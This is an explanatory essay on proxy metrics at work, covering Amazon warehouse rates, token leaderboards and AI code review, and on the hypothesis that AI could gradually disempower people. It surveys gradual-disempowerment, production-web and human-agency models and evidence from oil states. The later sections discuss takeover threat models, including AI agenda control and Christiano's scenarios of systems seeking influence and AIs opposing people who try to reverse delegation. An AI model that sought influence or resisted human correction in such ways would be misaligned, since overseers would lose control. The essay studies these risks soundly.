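Software can also give workers control that most jobs don't. Uber's program assigns rides and sets fares, but drivers decide when to work. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used records of these decisions to estimate how much this flexibility is worth to drivers. If a driver turns down $20 an hour on Tuesday afternoons but takes it on Tuesday evenings, her time in the afternoon must be worth more than $20 an hour to her. The researchers used many such choices to estimate the least that drivers would accept for each hour of the week, and how far drivers' earnings exceeded it. This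 surplus was more than twice what drivers would have had under less flexible arrangements.

One author worked at Uber, and people who choose to drive for it probably value flexibility more than most. Even so, the benefit is large, and it increases drivers' agency, because they can fit the work around a sick child or a college course without asking permission. The estimate covers only the choice of hours. Once a driver has accepted a ride, she has little say over what it pays, and if the company closes her account, she may struggle to find a person who will listen to her side.

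### The reverse centaur

In chess, a *centaur* is a person who plays with a computer's help and remains in charge. The writer Cory Doctorow uses *reverse centaur* for the opposite arrangement, in which the machine directs the work and the person does whatever the machine can't. His main example is an Amazon delivery driver working under cameras that track where he looks. In Doctorow's view, the driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

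Pickers in robotic warehouses are a good example of people working to a pace and targets set by software. The robots save them miles of walking, which many probably welcome, but walking also rested their arms and backs between items. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon expected pickers there to handle as many as 400 items an hour. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at the federal workplace safety agency, warned that injuries would increase if robots moved products faster and people had to keep up.

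The same technology can produce either arrangement. In another of Doctorow's examples, a hospital could give its radiologists a program that offers a second opinion on each scan, so that they work a little more slowly and miss fewer tumours. The hospital could instead dismiss most of its radiologists and have the rest approve the program's conclusions at high speed and take the blame for its mistakes. The second arrangement saves more money, so he expects hospitals to prefer it. His examples don't show how many people work this way, and plenty of people who use AI at work decide for themselves when to use it.

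Some of Amazon's software engineers believe they are losing that choice. In *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jacobs relays 2025 *New York Times* interviews in which engineers compared their work to that in the company's warehouses. Some teams had half as many developers as before but had to deliver the same amount of code. Engineers said using AI was optional in theory, but that they couldn't meet their targets without it. They now spent more of their time checking AI-written code.

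### Targets for using AI

By early 2026 several technology companies were measuring their staff's AI use in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and internal leaderboards ranked people by the number of tokens they used, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

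At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that covered the company's roughly 85,000 workers. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million per worker, as much text as several thousand novels. Such a high total is plausible because an AI program working through a long task may reread the same material at every step, but this also makes the count very easy to inflate.

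Some Amazon staff inflated their token use. The company had introduced MeshClaw, a tool for creating *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks such as sorting email or releasing code without step-by-step instructions. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that people set agents to work on unnecessary tasks to use more tokens. The imaginary call-centre clerk who rushes his callers still answers their calls, whereas an agent that sorts email nobody needs sorted only improves its owner's place in the ranking.

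Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but one employee told the *Financial Times* that managers were looking at the numbers anyway, and that some colleagues were very competitive. A leaderboard with no bonus attached seems to have been enough to motivate people. The reports rely on a handful of unnamed employees, so it is hard to know how many people wasted tokens or what share of the tokens they wasted.

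The companies had a sensible reason to push employees to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working unless someone gives them a reason to. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. If that is typical, token counts were a fair sign of a good engineer before anyone ranked people by them.

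Meta reportedly stopped its leaderboard in April after press coverage, as heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* notes. Amazon closed its own, KiroRank, on 29 May. In *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee 'Tokenmaxxing'* (2026), a spokesperson says that some employees had set up KiroRank informally, and that the company never meant it to encourage people to use AI "for usage's sake". According to the Miami Herald, Amazon replaced it with "normalized deployments", which counts AI-assisted code that goes into use.

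Amazon then sent its engineers new guidance in September and published it on 27 October. The guidance called token use, the rate of AI tool adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" measures of a team, as The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* reports. The 80 per cent goal measured the rate of adoption, but news reports describe the end of the leaderboard and not of the goal. Amazon also told engineers that it was "a finding, not a failing" if AI didn't help with their work, and that it preferred to judge people by long-term outcomes.

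The guidance still allows managers to use these counts "with care and judgement", and Amazon hasn't capped anyone's tokens. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, said the company now looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software. This is a better proxy than tokens because a launch at least reaches customers. But engineers can inflate it by splitting one launch into three, so it will need monitoring too.

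### More code, and fewer people reading it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. He measured productivity by finished work rather than tokens, using the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the product. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

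The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method Propper and colleagues used for hospital waits. Their comparison group was developers whose AI use didn't change at the time. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept rising as developers used AI more. On their preferred estimate, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two other methods gave smaller effects that weren't statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time, but they accept that its exact size is uncertain.

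The researchers also looked for gaming. The easiest way to inflate the count would be to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so developers weren't just padding the count with routine maintenance. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make crude gaming unlikely, although the longer pull requests are weaker evidence because an AI tool can easily write 60 lines where a person would have written 30. The researchers acknowledge that none of the checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

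The strain fell on code review, where a second developer reads changes before they go in. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. A reviewer who approves twice as much machine-written code without comment is close to the position of Doctorow's radiologist.

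So far the product doesn't seem to have suffered. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Review is also how programmers learn what their colleagues have built, and a team could lose that knowledge long before it noticed. The multitask model would predict the pattern, because the company counted merges but not code review.

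Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. A manager who counted activity could therefore conclude that AI had nearly tripled her team's output, while one who counted releases would see a much smaller gain. Slow human review could be one reason for the gap, but each release may also contain more now, or users may need time to find new software. Still, the benefit of AI looks smaller the closer the measure gets to what users receive.

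### Why the token counts went and the warehouse rates stayed

Amazon paid for the tokens its engineers wasted, but its warehouse workers bear much of the burden of the wear on their backs. Token bills arrive quickly and finance departments notice them. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April, and its chief operating officer said the spending was getting "harder to justify", according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’*. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

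When a picker takes three unpaid days off to rest her shoulder, Amazon saves her wages. It does bear some of the cost of injuries, through compensation claims and replacing people who leave. Government fines add little for a company that made a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023. The Senate HELP Committee found that federal inspectors had proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations over two years.

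The two measures also differ in how well they serve Amazon's owners. Amazon loses money when an engineer uses extra tokens for nothing, because it has to buy them. But it sells the items that workers pick, so faster picking makes its owners money, much as faster machines did for the owners of the cotton mills.

The engineers' ability to object probably also helped. The *Financial Times* published their complaints on 12 May, and KiroRank closed 17 days later. Engineers are expensive to replace, and executives work alongside them. Warehouse workers have complained for years to reporters, unions, regulators and senators, with far less effect on the rates. Amazon went several months in 2020 without writing up warehouse workers for being too slow, so it could presumably do so again if it had a strong enough reason.

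The engineers' experience suggests that the cost to Amazon mattered more than their complaints. In 2025 they also complained about shorter deadlines and smaller teams, which made their work harder but saved the company money, and Amazon still judges engineers partly by how fast they deliver features. They had the same access to journalists on both issues, but they seem to have got rid of only the token rankings, which were expensive for Amazon. This is only one company over about eighteen months. The rankings were also new, so nothing else depended on them, whereas Amazon's promise of next-day delivery depends partly on how fast people pick orders.

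## How could serving proxies lead to a gradual loss of human control?

Amazon couldn't send out most of its parcels without people to pick the orders, so it has to offer wages and conditions that attract enough of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, sets out the hypothesis that people could lose control of their future once firms, governments and other institutions can manage without them. It argues that this could happen even if no AI system ever plots to seize power.

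### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies and governments serve people, at least roughly. *Gradual disempowerment*, an assessment by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that these institutions also start wars and cause pollution. But under them the population has grown far larger and richer, and people live longer.

Institutions serve people partly because people have explicit control over them. Voters can remove a government, shareholders can replace a board, and customers can shop elsewhere. Institutions also tend to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation, which is called *implicit alignment*. For example, a government funded by income tax needs workers who are healthy and skilled enough to earn good wages, so it has a reason to pay for clinics and schools even if its ministers care about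 neither.

AI that replaces human work would remove that reason. It could also weaken explicit control, though less obviously. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI system and sees the share price plummet because the system's strategy was better. The board keeps its legal power to give orders, but using it badly hurts the company. Officials might likewise no longer understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it. Even the power of the vote comes partly from the state's dependence on people, since an election changes a government only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result.

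Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to follow institutions' existing bad incentives more aggressively. A program that does exactly what its target rewards won't break a rule for a customer in trouble, refuse an order or talk to a journalist, as some employees do. But employees aren't a reliable safeguard, since those at Wells Fargo opened the false accounts themselves. A bank could build a program that refuses fraudulent requests more reliably than a frightened employee does, but if it profits from the fraud, it has little reason to build one unless the law requires it.

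The last premise is that failures in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies has more reason to please them than to please its citizens, and the companies can spend their profits on lobbying. Media companies may use AI to make entertainment more addictive, then find that the same methods influence voters. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) adds that governments put visible crises ahead of slow structural risks. The paper is speculation about the world around 2049, but governments already tend to do this, and they might never prioritize a loss of control that didn't cause an obvious crisis.

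Institutions can also correct one another, as Parliament did when it shortened the working day in the mills. The argument holds only if the reinforcement is stronger than the correction, and nobody has shown that it would be.

### From one purchasing program to a whole economy

In a hypothetical example, a large bakery lets a program buy its flour, packaging and fuel. The program compares thousands of offers overnight and cuts the bakery's costs by 4 per cent. Rival bakeries adopt similar programs to avoid losing customers to cheaper bread. So far people have gained. Shoppers pay less, and the owners still decide what to bake.

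The flour mills now sell to programs instead of to buyers who bake a test loaf. The programs score mills on price, protein content and punctual delivery, so a mill that spends extra on flavour loses orders. The mills then automate too, as do the firms that supply their machines and power. Most of these firms need fewer workers, so a larger share of their income goes to owners instead of wages. The owners let other programs manage their investments, and judge those programs by the value of the portfolios. Those programs put nearly all the profits into whatever grows fastest, mostly computing, power stations and robots.

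| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bought by households | 70 | 100 |
| Bought by firms in order to expand | 30 | 900 |
| Households' share | 70% | 10% |

If GDP rose tenfold and households bought 43 per cent more than before, households would be better off, and a finance minister who judged the economy by GDP would be delighted. But households would now account for a tenth of all purchases, so firms would have much less reason to find out what they want.

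The falling share isn't a loss in itself. A bakery buys an oven to bake bread that somebody will eat, and a country that invests heavily for twenty years may give its people a much better life afterwards. People lose out only if nobody ever turns the extra capacity into something a person wants. The owners could do that at any time by telling their programs to sell some shares and build a park. But the wealth of owners who did this would grow more slowly than that of owners who kept reinvesting, and after some decades they would own very little of the total. The chain therefore depends more on whether owners ever stop reinvesting than on who buys the flour.

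Households in the table have suffered *relative* disempowerment, because their share of economic influence has shrunk while their living standards have risen. *Absolute* disempowerment would mean that people could no longer reliably meet their own needs. Relative disempowerment occurs without the absolute kind in the economist Pascual Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy where computers can do all the work essential to growth. As Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, total wages in the model never fall below their earlier level, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

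Competition between people and machines for scarce resources, such as land or electricity, could turn a loss of influence into a loss of living standards. If data centres outbid farmers for land, food prices could rise faster than wages or dividends. A government could prevent this by reserving land for farming, provided that citizens still had enough influence to make it do so. People who live comfortably but have little influence are therefore less secure than their living standards suggest.

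### Where the proxies come in

The purchasing programs pursued price, protein content and punctuality, and the investment programs pursued portfolio value. In both cases people wanted something more but asked for what they could measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued that AI will make this substitution more common. He gave the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But if they want to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error is little use, because no quick result will show whether they have succeeded.

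Machine learning, in which a computer improves by trying many variations and keeping those that score well, is very good at pursuing aims that are easy to measure. Christiano expected it to widen an existing gap between those aims and ones that are not easy to measure. Police could reduce reported crime without preventing crime, for instance by discouraging complaints. An investor could grow richer on paper while advisers manipulated him into thinking his money was having an effect.

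For a while, people would notice such failures and improve the measures. As the economy became harder to understand, they would need AI to find them, and they would have to judge that AI by something measurable too. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

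His prediction about machine learning has a weakness. Current AI systems learn partly by imitating human writing, which includes a lot of patient explanation, so Bob can ask one for the case against Alice and may get a useful answer. How long this lasts depends on what the AI companies reward. If they judge their systems by how often users return, Bob may get an answer he enjoys instead.

Christiano said this would happen if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. (The second half of his essay describes a more sudden failure, in which some systems seek influence for themselves.) Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that disempowerment could follow even if every system did what its operator intended, since an operator under pressure to raise profits can intend for the system to raise them.

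Catalini and colleagues use the idea of measurement to predict which work machines will take over first. Economists used to expect automation to spread through routine tasks. Catalini and colleagues think the dividing line is now whether someone can measure the result, however prestigious the work. They give each task two costs:

- cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))
- cost to verify = w × t / S

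In the first formula, H is how complicated the task is to measure, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private data. In the second, w is an expert's wage, t is how long the true result takes to appear, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task when the cost in the first formula is lower than a worker's wage. It can check the machine's work only when the cost in the second is within its budget for checking.

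Suppose that w is 100 and S is 10. An error in an invoice is discovered in about five weeks, or 0.1 years, so verifying the invoice costs 1. A bad choice of supplier may take five years to show, so verifying that choice costs 50. A firm willing to spend 20 can verify the invoice but not the choice of supplier. Doubling the firm's computing power halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying either. The choice of supplier then becomes cheap to automate but remains too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this region the *Runaway Risk Zone*. An economy that drifted into it would be a *Hollow Economy*, in which measured output is high but the benefit to people is falling.

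The gap widens largely because the paper includes computing power in only one of its two formulas. The paper recommends investing in better tools for inspecting AI systems, which would reduce the cost of verification. It expresses more doubt about using one AI system to check another, because two similar systems may share the same blind spots.

Experience could also become scarcer, because people gain it by doing the simpler tasks that firms automate first. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly supports a worker's judgement. This pattern fits the prediction, but it will take years to find out whether it leads to a shortage of experts.

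### Production loops that no person steers

Proxies explain why a firm might head in the wrong direction, but not why nobody would correct its course. AI researcher Andrew Critch focused on the second question in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where he told several versions of a story about what he called the *production web*.

In the first version, companies buy software that advises managers and soon find that it can manage staff directly. Firms that automate more of their decisions close deals faster, so the others follow. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, machinery and electricity, until they can operate without any outside company. They sell people many goods at very low prices. Courts can't find any harm, because under competition law they judge firms by their effect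 on consumers, who benefit from the low prices. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether this network is serving people or merely placating them. Eventually the network uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch then changed the story's details, but the ending stayed the same. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, he catches up with the others, and it makes little difference who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps firms on course because slower producers lose business. Samuel Butler had described much the same process in 1872, with manufacturers scrapping their slower looms. Critch concluded that making each AI system well behaved might not be enough,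 and that people would also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

A good objection to this is that a firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders would automate just as fully, trade with the same network of firms and produce about as efficiently. It is hard to see when such a firm would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Slow firms lose out to competitors, but a profitable firm doesn't have to poison its owners' water to stay competitive.

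The damage must be an external cost. Each firm uses only a little of the water, its owners suffer only a little of the harm, and many of the people harmed own no shares. This makes the production web a larger version of leaded petrol. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, so the story ends in disaster only if they can't do the same again. In one version, Critch supposes that governments find they can't shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

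### Counting who can decide

If people could lose control without any single dramatic event, a measure of how much control they have left would help. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a paper for the research institute RAND. Their measure uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

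A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Suppose a town's planning committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three who agree can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux track which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They identify three ways AI can change these.

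The first is *human disenfranchisement*, in which people stop taking part in decisions. If the town lets a program approve all house extensions, the number of people in a decisive coalition for them falls from five to zero.

In *AI enfranchisement*, programs join the group that makes decisions. The table shows what happens if the town keeps all five members, gives programs votes too, and still decides by simple majority.

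| People | Programs | Votes for a majority | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

No member has lost her seat or her vote. But with four programs, the people can overrule them only if all five agree. With six, the programs can outvote all five people.

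The third mechanism is *agenda control*, in which AI chooses the options that people see. Suppose a program shortlists three of forty possible sites for a new school. The committee still has its ten coalitions, all of them human, but no group of members can choose any of the other thirty-seven sites. Someone who examined only the votes on the shortlist would find nothing wrong. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options they had lost. Human officials have always drawn up shortlists, but a councillor can ask an official what he left out and why. She keeps most of her control if she can get an equally good answer about the program.

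In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive group must then include all of that coalition's members, so nobody outside it can make a difference. If the coalition consists of programs, people have lost their collective agency. But a human dictator also meets this condition, as a coalition of one, and so does a committee that acts only when it is unanimous, as a coalition of all its members. Judging whether people have lost collective agency therefore requires knowing who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

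Boudreaux gives practical reasons why the end state might be permanent, though the mathematics doesn't imply that it is. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of connected decisions would be expensive and complicated.

He suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. These measures are sensible, but they are also proxies. People may override a system less often because it has improved, and a company that wanted to look responsible could tell its staff to reject one recommendation in twenty. The model also doesn't explain why people would hand over their decisions or how likely they are to do so. For that it relies on the kind of competition Critch described.

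### Being used and being unneeded

Serving a system and being discarded by it are different conditions, though they are easy to conflate. In one respect they are opposites, because a system that uses people still depends on them. An Amazon picker who works to a punishing rate is being used, but the company needs her, and she and her colleagues can stop work. Someone whom no employer, army or government needs does not have that leverage.

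People can have considerable power when they withhold their cooperation. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Workers across the country went on strike, senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank refused him money. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the government buildings, but he could not govern without these people, and he gave up after four days.

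The argument that people will gradually lose this power needs a premise beyond the earlier evidence about proxies. The premise is that AI and robots will become able to do nearly all the work institutions depend on, including policing and fighting, and will do it more cheaply than people. Goodhart's law, value capture and the two banks' training dilemma all describe people who are still doing the work, and a society could serve bad measures for centuries without being able to replace anyone.

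Restrepo's model assumes that premise, but economists disagree about it. Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and probably less, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success to learn from. His figure now looks low because he relied on earlier evidence about what AI could do, and the systems have improved a great deal since. His reason is harder to dismiss, because Catalini and colleagues give a similar one for expecting unmeasured work to stay with people longest.

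Most people could lose their bargaining power well before machines can do everything. Partial automation may increase the power of the few whose work remains essential while reducing everyone else's. James Nasmyth's machine tools had some of this effect in the 1850s, when he halved his workforce and no longer had to fear a strike by the men he had dismissed. If a port automates its cranes but still needs twelve technicians, those twelve can close it by walking out.

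Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed." Catalini and colleagues reply that people will be missed, because somebody has to check that the economy's output is worth having. That is true if the aim is for the economy to benefit people. But in the Hollow Economy they themselves describe, firms keep producing without the checks. People are still needed there to make sure the output is good for them, but this gives them no bargaining power, because production can continue without them.

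Proxies can make it look as if a machine has fully replaced human workers when it hasn't. The bank's imaginary program, which closes any call it is unlikely to resolve within six minutes, would close more calls per hour than any clerk. A manager who judged by that number would dismiss the clerks, who are the people most likely to tell her that callers were going unhelped. A bad measure can therefore cause workers to be replaced sooner, although it can't make a machine able to do their work.

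People whose work is no longer needed may still have votes, property and the sympathy of others, but David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that these would be secure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined citizens who live on a state payment and can improve their position only by campaigning for a larger one, so that many become more or less full-time activists. They might have to compete with digital beings that seemed more deserving and cost less to support. This scenario is highly speculative, but its first part requires only that people rely for their income on a government that doesn't need them.

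In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano considered what would happen if people delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees and then changed their minds. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had built would be powerful enough to stop them. He said that almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose the change, and that almost all of them would be AIs.

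### Who finds the argument persuasive

Some people who already worried about AI find the argument convincing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, called the attempt by Kulveit and colleagues to make it "excellent all around" in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is potentially very important and wants more people to study it, but says it is very uncertain and gives no probability. Its reasons for doubt include the possibility that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that a future in which benevolent AI systems ran society might be a good one.

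Readers of the same essay on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how far technical work could help. One wrote that current plans for aligning AI are necessary but wouldn't be sufficient, because nobody knows what to do once they succeed. Another objected, pointing to *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Somebody would still have to be willing to correct a corrigible system or switch it off, and to accept the consequences, as the board did when it overruled its software.

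According to a summary of his interview by Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. This is one researcher's judgement, and it covers every route to that outcome, not only gradual disempowerment.

Estimates of the probability that people lose control this way can differ widely because the argument has three steps. AI has to replace nearly all the human work that institutions need, institutions then have to stop serving people, and people have to fail to correct them in time. If someone gives each step a 90 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all three is about 73 per cent, but at 50 per cent per step it is 12.5 per cent.

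## Do institutions neglect people they no longer need?

History offers a partial test of the claim that institutions stop serving people whose work they no longer need. Every government has needed some of its people's work, but some have needed unusually little. A government with a large oilfield can hire a few thousand engineers, many of them foreigners, and raise more money than it could by taxing every farmer and shopkeeper. If implicit alignment matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues think, such governments should be less attentive to their people than other governments are.

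### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a government funded largely by payments from abroad a *rentier state*. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring their reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. States that relied more on oil were less democratic, even after he controlled for differences such as income and religion. The pattern held outside the Middle East and was stronger in poor countries than in rich ones.

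Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually help people organise.

The argument about taxes is the closest to implicit alignment, and the case studies Ross reviews are divided on it. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. Laurie Brand argued that pressure for political representation grew in Jordan when its income from foreign aid and from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that their rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts,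 mostly in the countryside, without producing pressure for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected Ross's conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country mainly with its own past. When a country came to rely more on oil or minerals, it didn't tend to become less democratic, and in many of their tests it became more democratic.

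The results differ partly because some studies compare countries with each other and others compare a country with its own past. Suppose a dictatorship has oil and its democratic neighbour has none. Comparing the two suggests that oil hinders democracy. But if the dictatorship was already a century old when drilling began, oil can't have created it. Some older feature of the country, such as a weak parliament, may explain why it is a dictatorship now. Comparing the country with its own past removes the influence of any such feature that stays the same.

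Ross's measure of reliance can also mislead. If a country exports $10 billion of oil and produces $90 billion of everything else, oil exports are 10 per cent of GDP. If a dictator's misrule then cuts the rest of the economy to $45 billion, the same oil exports become 18 per cent. The country looks more reliant on oil because it has a bad ruler. Measuring oil income per person avoids this problem.

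Comparing a country with its own past can also mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it had oil and still is one, so the comparison shows no effect. But without oil it might have become more democratic, as many other countries did. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by following similar countries that had few natural resources, but nobody can check directly how Saudi Arabia would have developed without oil.

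Oil's effect also depends on the period. Until about the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in many producing countries. Governments then took over the oilfields, just as prices soared. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after these changes. Averaging over two centuries hides this shift, whereas Ross's original data began in 1971. The combined evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual "resource curse". Oil seems to help existing dictatorships survive when the government collects the money, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

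Norway is the standard exception. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its GDP, which put it 16th in Ross's list of oil-reliant states, just ahead of Iran. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found its first large oilfield in 1969. It also puts its oil revenue into a national fund, spends only a small part of that each year, and still taxes its people heavily. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but since its government still needs taxpayers, it can't show what happens when a government no longer does.

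van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana beside Norway as a country that has done well from its resources. It is a harder case for believers in the curse, since it was poor at independence in 1966 and tops Ross's list of states that rely on minerals other than fuel. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. Latin America doesn't fit the curse either. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. He suggests that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, which gives the rich less reason to resist democracy.

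### Need without bargaining power

Most of this evidence is about whether people can choose their government, which is different from whether the government neglects them. Kuwait has often treated its citizens generously, with free health care, subsidised housing and government jobs. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's rulers feared that protest would spread and announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Equatorial Guinea's rulers also became rich from oil but spent little on health, and the country's child vaccination rates have been among the lowest in the world. So rulers who don't depend on their people's taxes may still look after them, but the people have little protection if their rulers neglect them.

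The Gulf states also have millions of people they need but treat badly. Nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have far fewer rights than citizens. Slave owners likewise depended completely on their slaves. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work without suffering something worse. The loss-of-control argument should therefore be about losing the power to refuse, which people can lack while still working.

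In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites granted the vote to prevent revolution. Promising the poor money would not have been enough, because the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue unless they could vote for them. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in one year out of ten, and a successful revolt would be worth 50 to them. The rich could promise them 10 a year. But the poor know that the payments will probably stop when the danger passes, so the promise is worth little more than 10 to them, and they revolt. If they can vote, they can keep demanding the 10 every year, which is worth 100 over ten years, so they accept the offer.

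There is some good evidence that fear of revolt has helped extend the vote. Farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830, and Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the next year. But fear of revolt doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Women in New Zealand won it in 1893 after a campaign of petitions, and nobody expected them to revolt.

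If machines could do the work of police and soldiers, a revolt would be less of a threat, and on Acemoglu and Robinson's account a government would have less reason to grant new rights. Existing rights could also become less secure. Their argument depends on the vote being hard to withdraw once people have it, but that may be true partly because people can still strike and riot.

### The intelligence curse

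Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, applied the reasoning about oil to AI. Most governments and firms now become richer and stronger by investing in people, because educated and healthy people produce more. If AI did the producing, governments and firms would gain more by investing in data centres and power stations. Like the rulers of an oil state, they could then ignore everyone else without becoming poorer or weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) describes this scenario as AI becoming "the dominant factor of production".

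The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect. Oil pays for soldiers but can't replace them, so even the richest oil state needs people who will obey orders. AI might eventually replace the soldiers, clerks and tax inspectors as well as the taxpayers.

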